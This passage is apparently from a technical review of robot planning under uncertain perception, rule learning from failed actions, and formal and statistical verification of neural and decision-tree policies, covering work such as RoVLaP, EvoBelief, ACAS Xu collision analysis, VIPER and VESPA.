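### Planning with doubtful facts

The planner in ViPlan receives each fact as true or false, even if the model gave both answers nearly equal probability. RoVLaP, a system by Azran and colleagues, preserves this uncertainty by prompting the model to classify a statement as true, false or impossible to judge from the image, and reading the probability it assigns to each answer. If "impossible to judge" is the most likely answer, the statement gets a probability of 50%.

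The robot combines these probabilities as it collects more images. It multiplies its current odds for a statement by the odds from the new image:

new odds = old odds × odds from the new image

If two images each give an 80% probability that the cabinet is open, each contributes odds of 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, the robot multiplies these and ends up with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. An image that gives 50% leaves the belief unchanged.

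RoVLaP then lists the most probable combinations of facts until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and a planner looks for one plan that works for all of them. For example, if the bowl may be inside or outside the cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first so that the plan works in either case.

Azran and colleagues tested this on ViPlan's household tasks without the privileged information about hidden objects. GPT-4.1 supplied the answers or actions for every method.

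| Tasks | Model chooses the actions | True-or-false grounding | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Hard | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

The percentages suggest there were only about 15, 14 and 9 tasks, but RoVLaP's lead is large. It also needed far fewer new plans, calling the planner an average of 1.9 times on the hard tasks, compared with 10.3 times for true-or-false grounding.

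In ViPlan's household tasks, GPT-4.1 had privileged information from the simulator about the contents of the cabinets, which a robot in a real home would not have. With this information, the model solved 88% of the simple tasks by choosing the actions itself. In the study that left it out, the model solved only 20% and did worse than true-or-false grounding on both simple and medium tasks. The two studies differ in other ways, so the missing information may not explain the whole drop.

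RoVLaP assumes that the facts are independent, apart from constraints it can derive from the planning domain. Azran and colleagues call this an approximation. RoVLaP also multiplies the odds as if each image were new evidence. If the robot takes two almost identical pictures and the model makes the same mistake in both, the robot becomes more confident of something false.

Azran and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually have a plan that works from its true situation, as long as that situation does not change while it looks. The proof assumes that the model leans towards the correct answer in every image that shows the relevant fact. A model that mistakes an open window for a closed one does not meet this condition.

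### Correcting a written assumption from experience

When an action fails, the agent gets evidence that it relied on a false assumption. If the assumption is written down, the agent can compare it with what happened and correct it.

The simplest correction is to update the agent's beliefs without changing its rules, as ViPlan does with checks before and after each action. Merler and colleagues tested these checks in an early version of Blocksworld in which every move had a 10% chance of failing. The hard tasks need at least eight moves, so the chance of completing one without a failed move is at most 43%. InternVL3.5 38B solved 68% of the hard tasks, compared with 60% when moves never failed. The checks therefore seem to catch most failed moves, at least where the model's perception is accurate. The study did not test the method without checks, so it does not measure exactly how much they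 help.

Checks like these do not fix a rule that is wrong. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns new rules from its failed predictions. A language model predicts whether each action will succeed, and the agent compares the predictions with the results. The language model then looks through the record for general rules and turns them into short Python functions. One such rule is that an attempt to make something fails if there is no table nearby.

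The agent keeps a limited number of rules, choosing those that together correct the largest number of wrong predictions. It then tests each proposed action against them. If a rule and the language model give different predictions about whether the action will work, the agent uses the rule's prediction and receives an explanation and a suggested alternative.

Zhou and colleagues tested this in Mars, a survival game whose rules can contradict common sense. In some versions, cows shoot arrows. After several rounds of learning, the learned rules corrected 92.3% of a set of predictions that the language model had got wrong. The agent's average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent reached a success rate of 98% after four rounds, compared with 95% for the best earlier methods.

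The agent did worse when several of the game's mechanics changed at once. Its reward was only 1.3 when all three kinds of change applied, and an older method did better with some pairs of changes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules suit specific mechanics and do not capture more complex ones.

The agent's formula for choosing rules also has a weakness, because it counts the wrong predictions a rule corrects but does not subtract the correct predictions it makes wrong. For example, the rule "making a table always fails" would get credit for every failed attempt that the language model had predicted would succeed. Agreement with past failures is also weak evidence for a rule written to explain them.

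Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, address this by requiring new evidence. Their agent stores each rule as a hypothesis that an observation can refute:

condition and action ⇒ observable result

The agent stores these hypotheses separately from its beliefs about the current scene. It discards the beliefs at the end of each task but keeps the hypotheses for the next one. This separation matches the distinction between a wrong belief and a wrong rule, and lets the agent correct either without changing the other.

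A surprising result that prompts a hypothesis does not count as evidence for it. In the household tasks, a hypothesis can guide the agent only after it has held for at least two different objects in at least two different tasks. At least one of those successes must come from a decision that the hypothesis did not influence. If the agent later finds a counterexample, it narrows the hypothesis to the cases the remaining evidence supports, or stops using it.

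One learned rule shows how an agent can find a missing precondition. The language model assumed that the robot could cool an object with the fridge from anywhere in the kitchen. In ALFWorld, this works only if the robot is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. The agent formed this rule after a task with bread and confirmed it with lettuce. Three tasks later, when it had to cool a mug, it went to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. A version that could not use learned rules tried to cool the mug from the countertop, which had no effect, and was still stuck at the 50-decision limit.

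Across 134 ALFWorld tasks, the learned rules raised the success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 (23.9 percentage points) and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4 (31.3 points). The gains shrank to 11.2 and 21.6 points when the agents with and without the rules could both look up what had happened in earlier tasks, so a record of earlier tasks provides some of the same information as the rules. These results are not comparable with the 98% in *WALL-E 2.0* because the two studies used different language models and Wang and colleagues allowed only one attempt at each task.

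Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when a correct rule becomes false. In MiniGrid, a grid world, the agent had to find out which of three keys opened a door. After 20 rounds, a different key started to work without warning. When its rule failed, the agent dropped it, tried the other keys and learned a new one. On layouts that the researchers had not used during development, it succeeded in 69.6% of the rounds, compared with 1.3% for the version without learned rules. It still succeeded when the researchers swapped the names of the colours and rooms, which suggests that its rules came from what it observed and not from associations with the words.

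Without its experiments, the agent did no better in MiniGrid than the version that could not use learned rules. A household robot that experiments may break something, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such experiments would need strict limits on risk or a person's approval.

All of Wang and colleagues' tests used text, so the agent did not have to interpret images. This matters because an agent can test a rule only if it knows whether the rule's condition held. *EvoBelief* treats a test as inconclusive if the agent did not observe the condition, which prevents some mistakes. But if a robot with a camera mistakes a closed fridge for an open one, then tries to cool a mug and fails, it would count the failure as evidence against a true rule. If its model judged whether things are open as poorly as GPT-5.2 did in ViPlan, the robot could end up discarding true rules.

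### The same assumption inside a network

A learned policy can depend on the same assumptions without having them written down anywhere. Suppose that in every training example, the fridge was already open when the robot arrived with something to cool. The network may learn to put the object straight in. Its weights contain no explicit rule that the fridge must be open, so when the robot bumps into a closed door, nobody can find the rule and check it against what happened. Someone could train the network on new examples with closed fridges, but would then have to run it again to see whether it had learned to open them and whether anything else had changed.

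A network also has an advantage here because it does not have to decide whether a half-open door counts as "open" before it acts, and it may respond sensibly to differences that no symbol in the planning domain describes. The symbolic robot in ViPlan could fail a whole task because of one wrong answer to a question that was hard to answer with yes or no.

People have to look for such an assumption from the outside, as Merler and colleagues did with the blank images. Their test showed that the model could work without the images. To learn which parts of the text it relied on, they would have had to vary the text too.

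## Can a learned policy be verified directly?

A trained network is a formula with fixed numbers as weights, even though it contains no written rules. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the output for a given input. A program can also calculate with a whole range of inputs at once, which sometimes proves something about the network without extracting rules from it.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates two questions that such a proof can answer. The first is whether any input in a given set makes the network choose a forbidden action, which concerns a single decision. The second is whether the robot can ever end up somewhere unsafe from a given set of starting states, which concerns the network and its surroundings together. The survey covers networks trained by trial and error with a reward, but most of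 the methods work on any network of the same form.

In one example, a robot reads distances from a laser scanner and can go forward, turn left or turn right. When an obstacle is directly ahead, it must never go forward, even if the readings are slightly off. A proof of this property covers only one decision, so the robot could still turn left into a wall, or reach the obstacle through a series of small moves that each looked acceptable. To rule that out, a verifier also needs a model of how the robot moves and must follow the robot's decisions over time. This is much harder, and the tools for it are less mature than those for single decisions.

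### Checking one decision

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor one metre wide, and x is its position between the left wall (0) and the right wall (1). A very small network sets how fast it moves sideways, back towards the middle:

speed = relu(x − 0.5) + relu(0.5 − x)

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Many networks consist of layers of weighted sums with a relu after each sum. The property to prove is that the speed never exceeds 0.6.

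A constraint solver looks for a counterexample, in this case an x between 0 and 1 that gives a speed above 0.6. Each relu is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it returns 0), so the solver can consider the cases separately. If x is at least 0.5, the second relu returns 0 and the speed is x − 0.5, which exceeds 0.6 only if x is above 1.1. If x is at most 0.5, the speed is 0.5 − x, which exceeds 0.6 only if x is below −0.1. Both cases require an x outside the range 0 to 1, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.4, the solver could return x = 0.95 as a counterexample, with a speed of 0.45.

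Bound propagation avoids the cases by passing a range through the network:

1. The input x lies between 0 and 1.
2. So x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the first relu returns something between 0 and 0.5.
3. The same is true of the second relu.
4. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 1.

The calculated bound of 1 is above the limit of 0.6, so it does not certify the limit. It does not refute the limit either, because a speed of 1 would require x to be at both walls at once, which is impossible. The calculation includes this case because it treats the two relus as if they had separate inputs.

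To fix this, the verifier splits the range at x = 0.5 and repeats the calculation on each half. In the left half, the first relu always returns 0 and the second returns at most 0.5. In the right half, the second always returns 0 and the first returns at most 0.5. The speed therefore never exceeds 0.5, which proves the property. Marzari and colleagues class this method as reachability analysis, because it encloses every output the network can reach. If the enclosure contains no forbidden output, the network is safe for those inputs. If it contains both forbidden and permitted outputs, the verifier splits the inputs and tries again.

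Newer verifiers need fewer splits because they bound each relu with sloping lines instead of constants. Here, relu(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5x, and relu(0.5 − x) is at most 0.5 − 0.5x. The two bounds sum to 0.5, so the verifier proves the property without a split. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, tools that combine such lines with splitting outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

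Splitting can still produce too many cases to check. A network with n relus has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is 4 for this network but about 10⁹⁰ for one with 300 relus. Splitting the inputs has the same problem. Halving the range of each of the 9,216 inputs in a 96 by 96 pixel image once would give about 10²⁷⁷⁴ boxes. Verifiers avoid most of this work because many relus stay on or stay off throughout a small region and need no split. But verification is NP-hard, and every known exact method takes exponentially long on the worst cases.

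A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how often a network breaks the property, since a network that fails on one odd input gets the same verdict as one that fails half the time. Some tools therefore map the whole region of inputs where the network breaks the property. On one benchmark in the survey, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds. A method that samples the inputs mapped 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. Engineers can use such a map to choose new training examples.

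### The aircraft networks that passed the wrong test

The most studied networks in this field come from ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022) explain in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the original design looked up its advice in a very large table. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and chooses among five pieces of advice: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or do nothing.

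Most research on these networks dealt with single decisions. A typical property is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn. Proving this property does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because the network gives new advice every second and may change that advice halfway through a turn.

Bak and Tran checked for collisions directly, by working backwards:

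1. Start with every situation in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.
2. Calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations, and keep the ones in which they would have given the advice that led to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier situations remain, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active.

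If step 4 finds no more earlier situations, the system is safe. If it reaches a situation where the aircraft are far apart, it has found a complete flight that ends in a near collision. To keep the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. The check then only has to run the networks, so it works for a network of any size, as long as the network has few inputs.

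They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. The check still found collisions. These favourable assumptions make the result more convincing, because a bad sensor or a slow pilot can't explain the collisions. By rounding more finely, they also found cases in which the original networks, without rounding, failed. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe. The networks were an early prototype, so the result does not apply to later versions of ACAS Xu.

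### Proving a network safe in a planning domain

A network can also choose among the actions of a planning domain. The state is then a list of facts and whole numbers, and the written effects of the actions replace the flight model. Checking states one at a time soon becomes impossible, as it did for large delivery tasks. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) check groups of states instead.

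Their small example has two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 5, and an action that requires x ≥ y and lowers x by 1. For instance, x could be the charge in a cleaning robot's battery, y the charge it needs to return to its dock, and the action cleaning. The robot is stranded if x is less than y. The condition x ≥ y divides the 36 states into 21 safe states and 15 stranded ones.

The verifier first ignores the network and finds that cleaning can take the robot from the safe group to the stranded group. This happens only when x equals y. For example, if both are 1, cleaning leaves the robot with no charge when it needs 1. The verifier then uses a constraint solver to check whether the network would choose to clean in any such state. This is the same kind of query as in the speed example, with the added condition that "clean" must score higher than every other action. If the network never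 cleans in those states, and no other action leads to the stranded group, a robot that starts in the safe group will never be stranded.

This technique is called policy predicate abstraction. Each query contains one copy of the network because it concerns one decision. A single query that searches for an unsafe sequence of 20 decisions needs 20 copies, and this approach quickly becomes too slow as the sequence gets longer.

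Grouping states can cause false alarms. The verifier may join a step into one state of a group to a step out of a different state in the same group, creating a path that no robot could follow. Finer groups prevent this, but each added statement can double the number of groups. Groups that are too coarse also make the solver consider a large range of inputs in each query. In 2022, the researchers had to choose the statements by hand.

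Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of statements. Their program starts with no statements. When it finds a path to an unsafe group, it tries to follow the path with real states. If the network chooses a different action at some point, the program adds statements that separate this state from one where the network chooses the expected action, then tries again. They tested the program on versions of Blocksworld, a sliding-tile puzzle, a transport task and a racetrack. It was the only method in the comparison that proved any policy safe, but nuXmv, the model checker that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used for the air-taxi copilot, was sometimes better at finding unsafe paths.

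Like other proofs about planning domains, these proofs assume that the current state and the action descriptions are correct. The method also lets the network choose an action whose preconditions are false, which ends the run. A cleaning robot whose network always chooses an impossible action would therefore pass, because it never becomes stranded. Detecting this requires a separate check, which Vinzent and colleagues leave for future work because it makes the queries much larger.

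### Following a robot through time

The positions and speeds of real robots vary continuously and are not limited to whole numbers. A verifier can handle this by repeating bound propagation. It starts with a box of possible states, bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in the box, and uses the equations of motion to calculate a new box that contains every possible next state. It then does the same with the new box. If no box contains an unsafe state before the time limit, the robot is safe for that long.

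The boxes tend to grow even when the real uncertainty does not. Suppose the possible positions form a square, and the motion turns the square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the tilted square has twice its area. If the verifier continues with that box, the next turn doubles the area again. After eight turns, the true square is back where it started, but the box has 256 times the area and may well touch an obstacle.

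*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this growth by splitting the boxes partway through a run as well as at the start, and by tracking how later states depend on earlier ones. The paper tests its verifier on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. The required property is false in four of these. The verifier proved the property in six of the other eight, and no competing tool proved it in either of the two it missed. The table shows some of these eight problems.

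| Problem | State variables | Steps | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not proved |

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Spacecraft docking has only four variables, but every tool failed on it. CORA, an older tool, was faster than the researchers' own verifier on the unicycle and navigation problems. The researchers attribute this to turning motion, because CORA can use tilted shapes while their verifier uses upright boxes.

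### Why a camera makes this harder

In all of these proofs, the inputs are a few numbers with a clear meaning, so someone can give the verifier a range such as "the distance is between 5 and 6 metres". No such formula defines which arrays of pixels show a mug. A verifier could start from one photograph of a mug and allow every pixel to vary a little, but images in a real kitchen don't vary this way. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. Pixel limits wide enough to include such changes would also include images of almost anything.

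Researchers therefore replace the camera with a program that generates an image from the state. The verifier starts with a box of distances and speeds, bounds the images the generator could produce, passes those bounds to the network, and then continues as before.

Estornell and colleagues build the generator from geometry, dividing the scene into objects and specifying how each one moves or turns in the image as the state changes. The verifier can then calculate limits for each pixel that are guaranteed to contain its rendered value. They tested this on simple drawings of a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum and a two-part swinging arm. For a kitchen, someone would have to describe how every visible object changes in the image, including its shadows and reflections.

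Other researchers train a network to generate the images. An early choice was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which takes the state and some random numbers and produces a plausible image. The random numbers vary the images but have no physical meaning. A proof has to cover a range of these numbers, and nobody can tell what conditions that range represents.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use an image generator that takes no random numbers. It is a world model, a network trained to produce what an agent would observe, and it produces exactly one image for each state. On four simulated tasks, its images were closer to the originals than a GAN's, and the verifier's bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. For the pole on a cart, a new way of choosing splits cut the share of undecided starting states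 from 21.88% to 8.18% in the same computing time. The proof covers only one appearance per state, so it does not account for changes in lighting.

The generator's training also rewards images that make the controller act as it does on the originals. This is sensible because an error in the background does no harm if the controller ignores it. If this reward has too much weight, though, the generator learns to suit the controller rather than to reproduce what the camera sees. Geng and colleagues found that the images then get much worse while the controller's actions barely improve.

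### A car that brakes by camera

The largest of these proofs concerns an automatic braking system for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and another uses that estimate and the car's speed to set the brakes 20 times a second. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a world model that takes the state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, as input. The range of each quantity is explicit, so a reader can see which conditions the proof covers.

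They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, their program first simulates many runs to look for one that fails. If it finds none, it tries several kinds of bound propagation, some forwards from the start and some backwards from a collision. The proofs cover 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds.

| Image generator | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failing run | Undecided | GPU-hours |
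|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Almost all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the program had not yet analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that analysing them all would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. This is a lot of computing for a car with two state variables and one obstacle, but a year earlier nobody had any result for the colour version at this braking rate.

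These proofs also cover one of the agent's beliefs, the distance estimate, whereas the proofs by Dennis and colleagues take the agent's beliefs as given. They allow for every error the network makes on the generated images, so a cell counts as safe only if the car stops in time despite those errors.

The guarantee carries over to a real car only as far as the generated images match real ones. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formal connects the two. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their colour images scored 0.823 against images that the generator had not seen in training, compared with 0.489 for a GAN. Both sets of reference images came from a driving simulator, so there is a second gap between the simulator and the road. If low sun never shone into the simulated lens, the world model has not learned to generate that glare, and the proof does not cover it.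 The false assumption is now in the image generator rather than the policy, and the generator is also a network that nobody can read.

### How far this is from a whole VLA

The table compares what some of the 2025 and 2026 proofs covered. The last row is a proof about part of a robot that uses a VLA.

| Task | Inputs to the policy | Size of the policy | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, by camera | 96 × 96 greyscale image | About 37,000 weights | 20 |
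| Braking by camera | 32 × 32 colour image and speed | About 220,000 weights | 238 |
| Indoor navigation with a VLA | 11 laser distances and 16 numbers from the VLA | 64 units | 1 |

VLAs have hundreds of millions or billions of weights, more than a thousand times as many as the braking policy. They also rely on attention, in which the network computes from each input how much each part should count. Verifiers designed for ReLUs have trouble bounding this computation. In the braking study, about ten GPU-hours were enough to prove 120 cells with an ordinary image network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with a larger attention network of 1.73 million weights. The larger network was the hardest to verify but judged distances more than twice as accurately.

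No formal proof about a whole VLA appears to have been published by December 2026. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, consider such networks far beyond what existing tools can verify, and verify a small part of the robot instead. In their design, called FEARL, a large network condenses the camera image and the instruction into a few numbers between −1 and 1. A small network then chooses the action from these numbers and the readings of a safety sensor. In one version, the large network is SmolVLA, a compact VLA, and the sensor is a laser scanner on a wheeled robot.

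The verifier checks the small network for every possible combination of the 16 numbers, so the result holds however the VLA interprets the scene, even if it mistakes a chair for a doorway. For the SmolVLA version, the verifier certified 91.2% of the small network's input space in about 45 minutes. The certificate is probabilistic, with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified space was certified wrongly.

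The verifier could not certify 8.8% of the input space, and a robot in a cluttered room may spend most of its time there. Corsi and colleagues cover this part with a filter that replaces unsafe actions as the robot runs. With the filter, the simulated SmolVLA robot had no collisions, but its success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. A related policy on a real robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the filter, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. However, 18 runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of about 15% with the filter.

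The certified properties are also narrow. They concern single decisions, such as not driving forward when the scanner shows something close ahead. Corsi and colleagues give the example that a glass should not stand near the edge of a table. Their method cannot express this rule because the scanner does not detect glasses or table edges. Most of what people would want from a robot that fetches mugs also depends on things the scanner does not detect.

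### What tests of a learned policy can guarantee

Testing has none of these size limits, but its guarantees cover only how often the policy fails under the conditions the tests were drawn from.

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives one way to get such a guarantee. The tester draws a new starting state for each run, along with random errors in the robot's readings and movements, and counts the failures. The Clopper–Pearson formula turns the count into a range for the true failure rate. At 95% confidence, the method produces a range that contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, however few runs there are. This holds only if each run is drawn independently from the stated distribution of starting states and errors.

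The choice of formula matters most when a robot does well. The usual textbook range is the observed rate plus or minus a margin:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

For ten successes in ten runs, the margin is zero, so this formula implies that the robot never fails. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives a success rate of at least 69%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a third formula, the Wilson interval, which gives at least 72%. For eight successes in ten runs, the Wilson interval is 49% to 94%, so a robot that succeeded in all ten runs is not clearly better than one that failed twice.

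Comparing two policies requires many more runs than most studies perform. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent runs of each policy, with a one-in-five chance of still missing the difference. They cite an audit of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, which found that many reported improvements were not statistically significant. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the number of runs needed by analysing results as they come in, so testing can stop early, and by giving credit for partly completed tasks.

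The percentage may not measure how reliably a particular policy works in a particular environment. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, each of the ten trials generates and trains a new policy, so the interval describes how reliably the method produces a good policy, not how reliably any one of those policies works. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* defines performance as an average over a distribution of environments, which can also hide a consistent failure. Suppose a robot drops every glass mug but handles all others perfectly, and one test mug in a hundred is glass. Its true success rate is 99%, and a long series of tests would confirm this, but it would fail every time in a home where all the mugs are glass.

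Physical tests cannot practically establish very low failure rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, or nearly seven months at one minute each, and any change to the network would mean starting again.

Simulated runs require fewer resources. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes statistical model checking, in which a program runs the network many times in a formal model of the task and estimates how often a property fails. Researchers have used it on a simplified racetrack, where a car must reach the finish without hitting a wall. The method works with any kind of network, but someone has to write the model, and the estimated failure rate applies only to that model.

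## Can a learned policy be turned into rules and then verified?

Existing tools can directly verify only fairly small networks. Another approach is to train a policy that is easier to check, usually a decision tree, to imitate the network. Each test in the tree compares one input with a fixed number, and each path through the tests is an if-then rule.

### Fitting a tree to a network's choices

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an early method of this kind, called VIPER. It needs a trained network and an estimate of how much future reward each action would bring in each state. It then works as follows:

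1. Let the network play, and record each state it reaches and the action it chooses.
2. Draw examples from this record at random, favouring states where a wrong choice costs the most.
3. Fit a decision tree to these examples.
4. Let the tree play, and label each state it reaches with the action the network would have chosen there.
5. Add these examples to the record and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

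The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to states that the network never reaches, and it needs examples of how to recover from them. Step 2 uses this weight:

weight of a state = value of the network's action − value of the worst action

In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. While the ball is moving away, every action might be worth 0.9, so the weight is 0. Just before the ball arrives, the right move might still be worth 0.9 and the wrong one −0.5, so the weight is 1.4. The tree can make mistakes where the choice of action doesn't matter, which keeps it small. On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with a perfect score and 769 nodes, or 385 if-then rules. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

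### Proving that a tree never loses

Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the ball and paddles move in Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. They wrote a simpler game in which a single paddle guards the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides. They set out to prove that the paddle never misses the ball in this game.

The proof only has to cover 40 steps, even though a game can go on forever. If every ball that starts in the top half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies each time it returns. A constraint solver therefore searched for a starting state in the top half from which the ball does not return within 40 steps.

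VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation, or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

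A test on Atari Pong measured how far the inputs could change before a decision tree chose a different action. It took just under 2.9 seconds per state. A similar test on a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of five states and was unfinished after an hour for the fifth. These tests measure only how stable a choice is, so a tree could pass while consistently making the wrong move.

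They also tried cart-pole, in which a cart must move to keep a pole upright. A tree with a single test got a perfect score, and the solver proved, using simplified physics, that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

### Using counterexamples to retrain a tree

Ten steps is a short time to balance a pole. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) used VIPER to make 21 new trees for a standard version of the task and checked them for up to 200 steps. It could not prove any of the trees safe for that long, and for 20 of them it found actual runs in which the pole fell too far or the cart left its track.

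One of these trees had a nearly perfect average score and failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states. At that rate, a tester would need about 25 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

VESPA uses such failures to improve a tree. Its verifier starts with a box of possible starting states, much as verifiers for networks do. The tree's tests cut the box into pieces, and the tree chooses a single action throughout each piece. Because each test involves only one input, the cuts run parallel to the box's sides and the pieces are also boxes. The verifier can therefore represent the tree's choices exactly and needs to approximate only the movement of the cart and pole.

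If a box reaches an unsafe state, the pole has already fallen, so training from there would teach nothing useful. VESPA traces the box back ten steps and starts half of the new training runs from that earlier region. The verifier then checks the retrained tree, and the process repeats.

König and colleagues compared this with retraining on only the ordinary starting states. In their other task, a car must build up enough momentum to leave a valley within 200 steps.

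| Task | Result | Before | Ordinary retraining | VESPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | At least 85.2 | At least 92.7 |
| Car in a valley | Trees proved to succeed from every permitted start | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

The counterexamples helped, though ordinary retraining came fairly close. On cart-pole, VESPA took two rounds to reach an average of 85 steps, while ordinary retraining took ten rounds. The verifier did not prove any cart-pole tree for all 200 steps, mainly because it ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs.

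The longer proofs also came with a drop in the average cart-pole score, from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the retraining runs stopped at 200 steps, while scored runs last up to 500. If so, retraining improved the trees during the steps the proof was meant to cover but made them worse afterward.

### Trees and networks on the same planning problems

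Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) compared trees and networks directly in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. They used the block-stacking and transport problems on which Vinzent and colleagues had verified networks, added two problems of their own, and trained tree ensembles to imitate the networks. Each tree in an ensemble gives every action a score, and the policy chooses the action with the highest total.

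The verifier again used predicate abstraction, but with a solver designed for trees. It was nearly always faster on the ensembles than on their teacher networks, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases, it proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, when it could not determine in 12 hours whether the teacher network was safe.

The ensembles were usually about as good as the networks at reaching the goal. Their fidelity, the share of states in which they chose the same action as the network they learned from, was close to 100% on every problem except Beluga, which is based on moving aircraft parts at Airbus. These results are for the best of many ensembles, since Jain and colleagues tried a range of sizes and settings and discarded any ensemble that was unsafe in simulation.

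Ensembles can still be too large to verify. A tree with four levels of tests has up to 16 endpoints, so 20 such trees have up to 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations of endpoints. Most of these are impossible because their tests contradict each other, so a verifier can skip them. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) handled up to 25 trees with up to 20 levels this way, but only when the trees had few inputs.

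In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller (2026) eased this limit. They store sets of states as compact diagrams, as Qu and Veres did, and follow all the states in a set at once. The table compares their fastest version with predicate abstraction on some of the harder ensembles. Each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

| Problem | Trees | Maximum levels | Predicate abstraction | Compact diagrams |
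|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six blocks | 20 | 8 | 3,153 s | 138 s |
| Eight blocks | 30 | 8 | 12,140 s | 1,459 s |
| Eight blocks | 30 | 15 | No verdict | 4,339 s |
| Transport | 20 | 15 | No verdict | 3,472 s |
| Eight blocks | 20 | 8 | No verdict | No verdict |

At least one version of the new method reached a verdict on 29 of the 30 ensembles, compared with 26 for predicate abstraction. However, an ensemble of 30 trees with 15 levels is hardly easier for a person to read than a network.

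### When the tree and the network disagree

A proof about a tree applies to a robot only if the tree controls the robot. The proof does not apply to the network the tree was trained to imitate, even if the two almost always output the same action.

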